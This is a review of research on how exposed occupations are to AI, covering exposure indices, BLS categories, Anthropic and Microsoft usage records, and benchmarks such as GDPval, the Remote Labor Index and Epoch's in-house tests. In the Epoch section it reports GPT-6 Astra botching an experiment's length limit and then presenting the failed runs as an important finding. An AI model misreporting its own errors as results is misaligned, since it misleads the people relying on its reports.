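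Their UK index also lowers the time AI must save for a task to count as exposed, from half to 25 per cent. The tasks are 44 general activities, such as writing short documents or counselling. Workers report how important each activity is in their own job, so two people with the same job title can have different scores. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each activity within each of 25 occupational groups and gave a probability for every label instead of choosing one. The average job scored 0.40, and 13 per cent of jobs scored above 0.5. Most manual, interpersonal and emotional activities were rated unexposed, while the ratings for cognitive activities were mixed.

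Applying the 2023 wording to the same activities raised average exposure to 0.54, even though its higher threshold should have lowered it. The resulting ratings also predicted reported AI use less well. Henseke and colleagues suspect that the 2023 rule overstates exposure because it forces an all-or-nothing label and tells the rater little about the occupation. Under their own rule, other models and shorter prompts gave averages between 0.35 and 0.43, a much narrower range than Yin and colleagues found under the 2023 rule. A more detailed rule may therefore reduce disagreement between models, though models can agree on wrong ratings.

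### Do the ratings match what people use AI for?

Records of actual use provide a check that doesn't depend on a rater's opinion, although they cover only one company's users. Mouchel and colleagues took 1,863 tasks that the 2023 study had rated as feasible (E1, E2 or E3) and measured how often a task with recorded Claude use had a higher rating than one without, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and the 2023 ratings scored 0.543. These tasks were rated either 1 (the model alone is enough) or 0.5 (further software is needed), so that distinction barely predicted which tasks people went on to use Claude for.

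Across all tasks, the 2023 ratings scored higher, at 0.766. This figure is inflated because Anthropic's measure of use leaves out any task that the 2023 study rated E0, so the ratings could not miss a task in use. The 2026 ratings scored between 0.642 and 0.670 on the feasible tasks, which is better but still far from reliable. Adding evidence mainly lowered the average score, from 0.465 to 0.311 before any fitting to Claude use, and did not improve the ordering.

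People also use AI for some tasks with low scores. The fitted version of the 2026 ratings classified 23.6 per cent of the tasks with recorded Claude use as unexposed. Most of these tasks include some drafting or documentation, but the worker spends more of the time on something else.

### Rating what AI could learn

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, replaced the question about saving time with one about training. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt a task many times and reward good results. This works best for verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked cheaply and objectively. The researchers had a language model judge how feasible such training would be for 17,951 O*NET tasks. Tasks that need a body scored zero. The model rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how reliably the result can be verified, whether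 a computer can simulate the setting, and how quickly feedback arrives. If *S* is the average of the eight ratings, the task's score is

score = (*S* − 1) / 9 × 100

A task with an average rating of 7 scores about 67. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks scored highest among occupations, at about 75 or 76 each.

Across all occupations, the index correlated at 0.912 with GPT-4's beta scores from 2023. Much of that correlation comes from physical tasks, which score low on both. Among tasks that a computer can handle, the correlation was 0.379 with GPT-4's scores and −0.102 with the human ratings. Writers, editors, physicists and biochemists were highly exposed on the 2023 measure but relatively hard to train AI for, because their output is difficult to verify or simulate. Counsellors and therapists had training scores slightly above the middle but low 2023 exposure, partly because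 of the rule on human interaction.

This index rates creative and scientific work as less exposed to AI than the 2023 ratings do, but it considers only one way that AI could improve, so a low score does not mean that AI writes badly now. Its eight features are based on the researchers' theory of what makes a task learnable, and nobody has yet compared the scores with what developers have automated. Three different models applied the rule consistently, giving occupational scores that correlated at 0.965 or higher.

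### Combining five measures

BLS combined five existing measures in four steps to produce the exposure categories it published in August 2026. Three of the measures are theoretical: the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, a version of the same method with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the rater, and an older measure that links ten AI applications to the abilities each job needs. The other two use records of what people do with Claude and with Microsoft's Copilot.

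1. It converted each occupation's score on each source into a percentile rank, the share of occupations that scored lower. For the 2023 study, it took the median rank across all six versions (alpha, beta and zeta, from humans and from GPT-4).
2. It took the median of the three theoretical ranks.
3. It took the median of the two usage ranks.
4. It ran a clustering algorithm on these two medians to sort occupations into the four levels of exposure.

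An occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and usage ranks of 0.6 and 0.2 would enter the last step with a theoretical rank of 0.7 and a usage rank of 0.4. For 75 of the 831 occupations, BLS had to estimate at least one missing rank.

Ranking occupations avoids much of the dispute over totals, since a rater who scores everything too high leaves the order unchanged. But ranks don't show how much work is exposed, so "very high" means only high compared with other occupations. The five sources are also not independent. The GPT-3.5 version reuses the 2023 rules, and the Claude measure counts only tasks that the 2023 study rated feasible, so an error in the 2023 framework could affect three of the five.

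Adding usage records also adds uncertainty. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found that switching from one platform's records to another's changed an estimate of AI's effect on employment by a factor of 1.9. BLS acknowledges that these records may overrepresent early adopters and do not show whether workers in a given occupation used AI on the job. It also warns that ratings by language models depend on the model and the prompt. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of the 2023 ratings, found that people who reused the scores did not always repeat the limits their creators had stated. The warning career planners are most likely to miss may be that a low category does not make an occupation safe from future technological change.

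## Which tasks do people hand to AI in practice?

People mostly use AI for programming, writing and finding information, which includes a good deal of analytical work and some creative work. The evidence comes from AI companies, which analyse conversations with their own products, and from economists, who survey workers. It provides little information about how well AI would do tasks that people haven't given it.

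### How a conversation becomes a task

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), the January 2026 edition of Anthropic's series on how people use Claude, sampled a million conversations with the Claude chatbot from one week in November 2025. It also sampled a million exchanges through Claude's application programming interface (API), which lets a company's own software send requests to the model. Claude itself read the anonymised transcripts and matched them to O*NET tasks. To protect users' privacy, the researchers dropped any category with fewer than 15 conversations, so rare tasks may be missing from the results.

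The data covered more than 3,000 different tasks, but use was concentrated in a few of them. The ten most common tasks made up 24 per cent of chatbot conversations, and the most common, correcting errors in software, made up 6 per cent. Computing and mathematical tasks accounted for about a third of chatbot conversations and nearly half of API traffic. Teaching and coursework were the second-largest category of chatbot conversations, at 15 per cent.

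Matching conversations to O*NET tasks has a basic weakness, because the text of a conversation rarely states the user's job. A lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist polishing a paper may both seem to be editing a document. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that OpenAI's classifier labelled more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. Most people edit as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report.

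Bick and colleagues avoided this problem by asking workers directly. They showed nearly 14,000 Americans the ten most important activities in their own occupations and asked which they performed and which they regularly used AI for. The survey's measure of AI use correlated at less than 0.4 with the records from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and the three companies' records correlated no better with one another. A ranking of tasks from any single company's records is therefore uncertain.

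### How Anthropic computes observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, turned Claude's usage records into a score for each occupation, which they call observed exposure. They used data from August and November 2025 and computed the score in four steps:

1. They kept only the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings had marked as feasible for a language model, alone or with further software.
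2. They counted a feasible task as covered if Claude's records held enough work-related use of it.
3. They gave a covered task full weight if the use was fully automated and half weight if it was augmentative.
4. They averaged the results across the occupation, weighting each task by the share of working time it takes.

In symbols, if *h* is a task's share of working time, *f* is 1 for a feasible task and 0 otherwise, *u* is 1 for a task with enough recorded use and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the weight from the third step, then

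observed exposure = sum over all tasks of *h* × *f* × *u* × *w*

Suppose a worker divides the day equally between four tasks. Companies have automated the first with Claude, and people do the second in collaboration with it. The third is feasible for AI but has no recorded use. The fourth is counselling clients, which the 2023 raters marked E0 (not exposed), though many people now do it with Claude's help. Observed exposure is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0 + 0, or 37.5 per cent. Counselling adds nothing because the measure excludes tasks rated E0. If it were included, it would count at half weight, like the second task, and raise the score to 50 per cent.

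A task rated E0 in 2023 can therefore never add to observed exposure. This filter probably removes some false matches, such as a gardener's question about pruning that the classifier mistakes for pruning itself. But it carries the limits of the 2023 ratings into data from late 2025. Low observed exposure in counselling or care work may reflect the 2023 rule on human interaction rather than how people use AI. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the 2023 ratings need updating.

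They also acknowledge that each step involves a judgement, including how much use is enough and how much more automation should count than augmentation. They tried many alternatives and found that the ranking of occupations barely changed. This supports using the measure to compare occupations, but the percentages depend on these choices.

### Predicted and observed exposure

People use Claude mainly for tasks that the 2023 study rated feasible for a language model alone. Massenkoff and McCrory report that these tasks made up 68 per cent of use, even though the 2023 raters put only about one task in seven in this category. Tasks rated not feasible made up 3 per cent of use, which leaves 29 per cent for tasks that need further software.

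The figure supports the ratings less than it seems to. Classifiers tend to put conversations under generic headings such as editing, and the 2023 rules gave text editing the highest rating. The figure also counts conversations, so a few very common programming tasks can dominate it. When Mouchel and colleagues counted each feasible task once, the 2023 ratings hardly predicted which tasks people used Claude for.

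AI had little recorded use in most of the work it could in theory speed up. The 2023 ratings imply that AI could speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there was 33 per cent. The predicted share was 90 per cent for office and administrative work. Euronews (2026) reports 77 per cent for the life and social sciences and 59.9 per cent for healthcare practitioners.

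The Decoder reports that computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 74.5 per cent, followed by customer service representatives at 70.1 per cent and data entry keyers at 67.1 per cent. About 30 per cent of workers were in occupations with no observed exposure, such as cooks, lifeguards, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics.

Programming and customer service are both near the top of the tasks people hand to AI, although programming has explicit rules and customer service has a large social component. Both kinds of work have text as input and output, and companies can build Claude into their own software to do them. Massenkoff and McCrory found that customer service tasks increasingly appear in API traffic, where a business has usually set up the process in advance.

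### Automation and augmentation

Appel and colleagues sort conversations into five patterns. In the two they count as automation, the user either hands over a task with little further exchange or only passes feedback to Claude until the task is finished. In the three they count as augmentation, the user learns about a subject, works on a task together with Claude, or asks it to check the user's own work.

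| Chatbot conversations | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

Automation did not become steadily more common, though it was still more common in November than in January. Anthropic also switched to a newer Claude model for the classification between August and November, which may explain a little of the change. By contrast, about three-quarters of API traffic was automated in November 2025.

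People may collaborate with AI on a task in one product and delegate the same kind of task in another. The latest edition of the index, from June 2026, compares ordinary Claude conversations with sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The median ordinary conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. People who write articles with a programming agent are probably unusual, but the comparison shows that writing an article with AI doesn't have to be collaborative.

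Automating a task also differs from leaving decisions to AI. When a user asks AI to translate a paragraph, it does the whole task but has little to decide. Anthropic therefore scores the AI's autonomy separately, from 1 to 5. Calculations and translations score lowest. Apps, websites, games and presentations score highest, because they require many choices that the user has not specified. So users leave the most decisions to AI in some of the work that involves a lot of design. The scores do not measure whether the AI chose well.

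### How often Claude succeeds

Appel and colleagues asked Claude to judge from each transcript whether it had completed the task. By this measure, it succeeded in 67 per cent of chatbot conversations, including 78 per cent of those about managing everyday life and 61 per cent of those about software development. A model can misjudge its own work, and the researchers checked Claude's judgements against a human's on only a small set of transcripts. They consider the results reliable for comparisons but not exact.

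Success fell as tasks grew longer. In API traffic it was around 60 per cent for tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45 per cent for those that would take five hours or more, falling to 50 per cent at about 3.5 hours. Chatbot success fell more slowly and, if the trend continued, would reach 50 per cent at about 19 hours. The API sample contains only single exchanges, whereas a chatbot user can correct a mistake and try again. The slower decline for chatbots suggests that human supervision helps with long tasks, although the two groups of users also bring different work.

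Task complexity made less difference. Chatbot success was about 70 per cent for requests that needed less than a high school education to understand and 66 per cent for those that needed a college education. The estimated speed-up was greater for more complex requests, at twelvefold for college level and ninefold for high school level. These records therefore give little support to the idea that AI stops being useful when work becomes intellectually demanding.

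Users choose which tasks to bring to Claude, so the success rates overstate what it could do across all work if people avoid tasks they expect it to fail. Better models might not raise the rates, since users may respond by bringing harder problems. The figures come from the Claude models of November 2025, which Anthropic has since replaced with more capable ones.

Taking Claude's success rates into account changes which jobs look affected. Appel and colleagues estimated "effective coverage", the share of a working day that Claude could complete successfully. Data entry keyers ranked near the top although Claude's records covered only two of their nine tasks, because one of the two, entering data from documents, takes up most of their time. Radiologists also rose, since Claude did well at interpreting images and drafting reports. But the measure includes all kinds of chatbot use, and some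 questions about scans may have come from patients or students, so it does not show that radiologists delegate this work.

### What people ask for and what the AI does

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) separated the user's goal from the AI's action in 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. For example, a person who asks how to fix a printer wants to repair equipment, while the AI only explains or instructs. A language model matched each conversation to any of O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which apply across occupations, once for the user's goal and once for the AI's action.

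Users' most common goals were learning and communicating, followed by teaching or explaining, and writing. The AI mostly provided, explained and taught. In 40 per cent of conversations, the user's goals and the AI's actions had no activity in common. The classification is rough, as the model's agreement with human labels was 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and people's agreement with one another was only 0.51.

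Copilot did best at communicating, explaining and writing, and worst at generating images and analysing data, as measured by completed tasks and users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down reactions. The image and data results come from a free chatbot in 2024 and are poor evidence about current tools for those tasks.

Tomlinson and colleagues then calculated how applicable AI is to each occupation. An activity counts only if it makes up at least 0.05 per cent of Copilot use. For each such activity, they multiplied

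completion rate × share of conversations where AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity × importance of the activity to the occupation

and added up the results. If an activity makes up half of a job's importance, with a completion rate of 0.8 and a moderate or larger contribution in half of conversations, it adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2. The researchers did this for goals and for actions, then averaged the two.

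Interpreters, writers and mathematicians scored among the highest, as they had in the 2023 ratings. The two measures correlated at 0.73 overall. Counsellors and social workers scored 0.25 as a group, slightly above engineers at 0.22. The Copilot measure has no filter based on the 2023 ratings, so work with people can receive a score. But occupations share activities, so a conversation in which Copilot advises someone on an ordinary problem may raise the score for counselling without showing that Copilot can treat a client.

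*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines newer Microsoft data on the version of Copilot that companies provide to employees. Looking up information was still common, but use was shifting towards creating content and communicating.

### Creative, analytical and ethical tasks

People use AI for analytical work. In Bick and colleagues' survey, preparing research reports and analysing data for trends were among the activities with the highest rates of AI use. Of the workers who do these activities, 60.7 per cent use AI for the first and 57.5 per cent for the second, according to the same researchers' summary, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026). Microsoft reported in May 2026 that 49 per cent of Copilot conversations in its office software supported cognitive work such as analysis and problem-solving (Chowdhry, 2026).

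Appel and colleagues estimated that the tasks in Claude's records also need more schooling than most, at 14.4 years on average compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the economy. They then asked what would remain of each job if the tasks in Claude's records disappeared. Travel agents would lose trip planning and keep ticketing and payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiations. This is a thought experiment, since people may still spend much of their day on a task that appears in the records. Even so, it contradicts the assumption that AI takes the simple parts of a job and leaves the demanding ones.

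The records provide less evidence about creative work. More than 80 per cent of Claude conversations that produced creative writing were personal, mostly fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry. Only 13 per cent were for work, such as video scripts and speeches. Observed exposure counts only work-related use, so it leaves out most of this activity. Novelists could therefore have a low score even if people used AI to write a great deal of fiction.

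Ethical reasoning is the hardest to find in usage data because it is usually part of another task. A manager who asks Claude to draft a redundancy plan may leave Claude to decide whose circumstances deserve consideration, but the task will be recorded as drafting a document. Guidance made up 11 per cent of Claude conversations in the June report and probably includes some moral advice, but the category does not show how much or whether the advice was sound.

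Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users from April 2026, asking what share of their tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than the observed exposure of their occupations, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. People with at least 15 years' experience put the current share about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often said it lacked judgement, awareness of context and the ability to reason about a particular situation.

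These answers show what experienced users believe, but nobody tested whether they were right. The respondents were also far from typical workers, since about 30 per cent had computing or mathematical jobs. Those who delegated more to Claude thought it could do more, perhaps because they had learned its abilities or had trusted it from the start.

### Why a task with no recorded use may still be automatable

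In 2023, raters judged that a language model alone could halve the time needed to authorise drug refills and send prescription information to pharmacies. This seems correct to Massenkoff and McCrory, but they found no sign of Claude doing this task. They suggest that legal constraints, the need for particular software, or mandatory human checks can limit use even when the model is capable.

The workers' survey found similar gaps. Only 16.8 per cent of medical secretaries used AI, though the prediction was 61 per cent, and Equitable Growth says that occupations built around sensitive records generally use it less than predicted. Use was also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance, where privacy rules and the consequences of errors matter. By contrast, 70.9 per cent of special education teachers used AI, about double the predicted rate. Much of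 their work is face to face, but they also plan lessons and gather information. Bick and colleagues found that AI use tended to exceed the predictions in jobs where workers had more freedom over how they worked.

Many people work without AI even on tasks where it is plainly useful. No activity in the survey had more than 70 per cent of its workers using AI. Those who had used AI for at least six months applied it to more of their tasks, which suggests that unfamiliarity is part of the reason others don't use it more.

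Data from a single AI product can miss a task that people do with other products. In Tomlinson and colleagues' data, legal support workers, mostly paralegals, scored 0.06, the same as construction helpers. Few people probably did legal work on a free consumer chatbot in 2024, and activities below the 0.05 per cent threshold did not count. But in Bick and colleagues' survey, workers who research laws and legal precedents reported using AI well above the predicted rate.

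A list of existing tasks can also miss work that companies have rearranged. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI, so some of the work may no longer match any task in O*NET.

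## How well does AI do complete pieces of professional work?

The best AI models now match or beat professionals on most office work that comes with a clear brief, but they fail most freelance projects in fields such as design, video and 3D modelling. In 2026, judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at least as good as a professional's on 84.9 per cent of the tasks in a test of office work and 6.3 per cent of the projects in a test of freelance work. Exposure ratings and usage records cannot show this gap because they do not compare finished AI work with a person's.

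### How GDPval works

The higher figure comes from a test that Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built at OpenAI to measure how well AI does the work that employers pay professionals for. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Within each, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those that work mainly on computers. This gave 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.
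2. They recruited professionals from these occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, who wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the product that a professional made in response, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.
3. Other professionals checked whether each task was realistic and typical of the job, and the writers revised it.
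4. AI models received the request and the files and produced their own version, with no chance to ask questions.
5. Graders from the same occupation ranked the AI's product against the professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took them more than an hour.

The graders worked on a subset of 220 tasks, five from each occupation. Every model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The grading was not perfectly blind, because some models have a recognisable style and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Pairs of expert graders agreed on 71 per cent of comparisons.

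The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which graders judged the AI's product as good as the professional's or better. Because ties count in the AI's favour, an AI that matches the professionals overall can score above 50 per cent. If it won 40 comparisons out of 100, tied 20 and lost 40, its rate would be 60 per cent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public GDPval leaderboard lists both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties rate, so two correct published figures for the same model can differ.

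In September 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of comparisons. By April 2026 the best model was GPT-5.5, which won or tied 84.9 per cent.

### How much time a good draft saves

Somebody still has to read the AI's product before using it, and redo the work if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the total time as

total time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

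where *M* is the time the model takes, *R* the time an expert takes to review the result, *w* the share of results that pass the review, and *H* the time an expert takes to do the task alone. In the graded subset, *R* averaged 109 minutes and *H* 404 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a *w* of 0.39, so the total was 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is only 11 per cent less than working without AI. For the older GPT-4o, with a *w* of 0.125, the total exceeded 404 minutes, so using it would have cost the expert time.

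With GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate as *w* and the other figures unchanged, the total falls to about 175 minutes, a saving of 57 per cent. That is enough for the work to count as exposed under the usual 50 per cent threshold. Most of the remaining time is review, which would take the expert nearly two hours per task even if the model never failed. The formula leaves out the cost of serious errors that a reviewer misses, which Patwardhan and colleagues say can be very high in some fields. It also omits the time firms already spend reviewing work by people.

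### Where the models lost

In 2025, the strongest models came close to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did badly in some occupations. Claude Opus 4.1 did better than the other models on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, where layout matters, and GPT-5 did best on plain text. All the models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours, and their win rates against the professionals fell steadily as tasks got longer.

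Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions fully, and GPT-5 because of poor formatting. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files by viewing them as images, and let it choose the best of four attempts, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Other experts then rated a sample of GPT-5's losing products. They most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29 per cent of the products bad or catastrophic, including about 3 per cent that would have been dangerous or harmful in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis.

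### What GDPval leaves out

Each GDPval task starts after somebody has decided what needs doing, collected the files and described the product they want. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this preparation helps by cutting the requests to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

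GDPval also excludes work that depends on talking to other people, confidential personal information, a firm's own software or extensive knowledge that nobody has written down. The models do not revise their work after a client's comments, and nobody is held responsible for errors. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether AI can do these parts of a job. For example, a client may still need an accountant to decide which report to prepare, even if AI can match the accountant's reports.

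### Workers' scores for thousands of tasks

GDPval covers 44 occupations in depth, while *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (latest version July 2026) covers nearly all occupations with much shorter pieces of work. Researchers at MIT started with O*NET tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10 per cent of the time. They collected up to two examples of each task and had five models from a pool of 41 answer each example. People with experience of the job scored the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge them. The table, based on more than 60,000 evaluations, gives the share of answers that reached each of the three highest scores.

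| Score | Meaning | Answers with this score or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Usable without edits, meets the minimum requirements | 60.0% |
| 8 | Usable without edits, as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Usable without edits, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

Longer tasks had lower success, but the decline was gradual. If *T* is the time in minutes that a person needs for the task, the estimated chance of a score of 7 or more is

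*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ *T*))

This gives about 68 per cent for a ten-minute task, 62 per cent for a 100-minute task and 55 per cent for a 1,000-minute task, which is about two working days. In 2025 METR, which tests AI models, had found a slope about four times as steep, mostly on software and research tasks with clear right answers. The MIT researchers checked several explanations and think the difference is most likely due to the kind of task.

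Kinds of work differed less than the debate about safe skills might suggest.

| Type of occupation | Answers usable without edits | Average time a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 hours |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4% | 14.1 hours |
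| Community and social service | 61.5% | 11.2 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |

Analytical work lagged behind clerical work by about eight or nine points, partly because the analytical tasks were longer. Legal work came last, though this estimate uses only 600 evaluations. Arts and media occupations were close to management and computing, so creative occupations did not stand out as especially hard. The high figure for repair work covers only tasks that involve substantial writing, and the figure for social services does not measure whether a client would accept counselling from a machine.

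The best models improved quickly during the study. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, their success rate rose from 60 per cent in mid-2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. But even at the end of the period, they reached 80 per cent only on tasks that take a person five minutes or less. If the trend continued, success rates would reach 88 to 97 per cent by 2030, depending on task length, but the researchers consider this the fast end of what is likely.

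Every prompt contained all the information needed, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. They could not open files or discuss the task with anyone. This setup probably raised scores on tasks where the hard part is gathering information, and may have lowered them on tasks that need a long document.

### A test of all 35 O*NET skills

Neither study measures skills such as critical thinking or negotiation separately. Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, tried to do so with 263 text prompts covering all 35 skills in O*NET. They gave the prompts to four models (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Large) and scored the answers from 0 to 100. Mathematics (73.2) and programming (71.8) scored well above the other skills. Active listening (42.2) and reading comprehension (45.5) scored lowest, followed by speaking, writing and social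 perceptiveness, which scored between 48.5 and 51.5. The group of skills that includes critical thinking averaged 57.9, near the middle.

This ranking is weak evidence that communication and social skills resist automation because of how the answers were scored. A program, not a person, gave points for completeness, depth and signs of reasoning, with a bonus for difficult prompts. It gave extra credit for calculations in mathematics and for working code in programming, the two skills that came first. It also favoured long answers. The models scored 53.2 on easy prompts and 61.0 on hard ones, a difference Jadhav and Danve attribute to the scoring rather than to better problem-solving. The scoring probably also penalised short correct answers to reading questions, so the reading comprehension score is poor evidence that the models read badly.

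Jadhav and Danve also report that models tend to score lower on the skills that matter most in occupations where people use AI heavily. But the correlation was only −0.196, and one at least this strong would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if there were no relationship.

Testing with text prompts also changes what some skills mean. In the negotiation prompts, a model reads about several parties and writes a strategy, but there is no other side to respond. For active listening, it reads a passage. Both tests may measure useful knowledge, but a person who writes well about negotiation can still be a poor negotiator, and the same may be true of a model. The models tested were also well behind the best available in 2026.

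### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI can complete projects that clients paid freelancers to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index covers 240 projects in 23 fields, including software, design, architecture, data analysis, game development and video animation. The projects total over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. Scale AI, which developed the index with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took about 11.5 hours and cost about $200. People compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good.

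The scores in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* were low but rising fast in July 2026.

| Model | Projects completed, of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at the index's launch | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1 per cent. The first and last rows of the table are less than eight months apart.

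To avoid handicapping the models, the Center for AI Safety gave each one up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs for 3D modelling, video, audio and design. A second AI agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Most projects still failed. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone still looked unprofessional. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished.

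Such work is hard to judge. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall verdicts on older models matched those of people. The AI judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human judges did. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the model to notice the fake bathroom picture, and AI agents are still weak at using 3D software.

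Unlike in GDPval, success did not fall as projects got longer. Models failed at some jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a game by playing it, but took only minutes to complete some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. Their weakness with graphical software may not last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long per task.

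### Work at a research institute

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and judged them by the standard it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

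In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the grading criteria on average. Epoch's threshold for handing a task to AI is 100 per cent. The researchers warn that 65 per cent does not mean AI is two-thirds of the way there, since the models may have met the easier criteria. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

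A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

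These results come from a few tasks at one organisation, and Epoch's standard may be stricter than many employers'. The choice of tasks also makes it more likely that AI will fail all of them, because a test that drops each task once AI can do it keeps only the tasks AI still fails. Before the October round, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

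### Why the results diverge

Part of the spread in results comes from the standard used to judge the work. In the MIT study, 60 per cent of answers were usable, but only 27 per cent were better than an average worker's. The standard cannot explain the gap between GPT-5.5's two scores, though, because GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. Both also supply the brief and the files. But GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require 3D models, video or audio, and hours of work in specialised programs.

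Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test. They expected progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but found the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate a whole profession.

Another explanation is that AI does better on work that is easy to check. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Epoch's results fit this view, since the models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments or interpreting results. A plausible reason is that verifiable tasks are easier to train models on, and that a model can improve its own draft only if it can tell that the draft is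 poor. A failed test shows that code needs fixing, but there is no similar test for a weak choice of research question.

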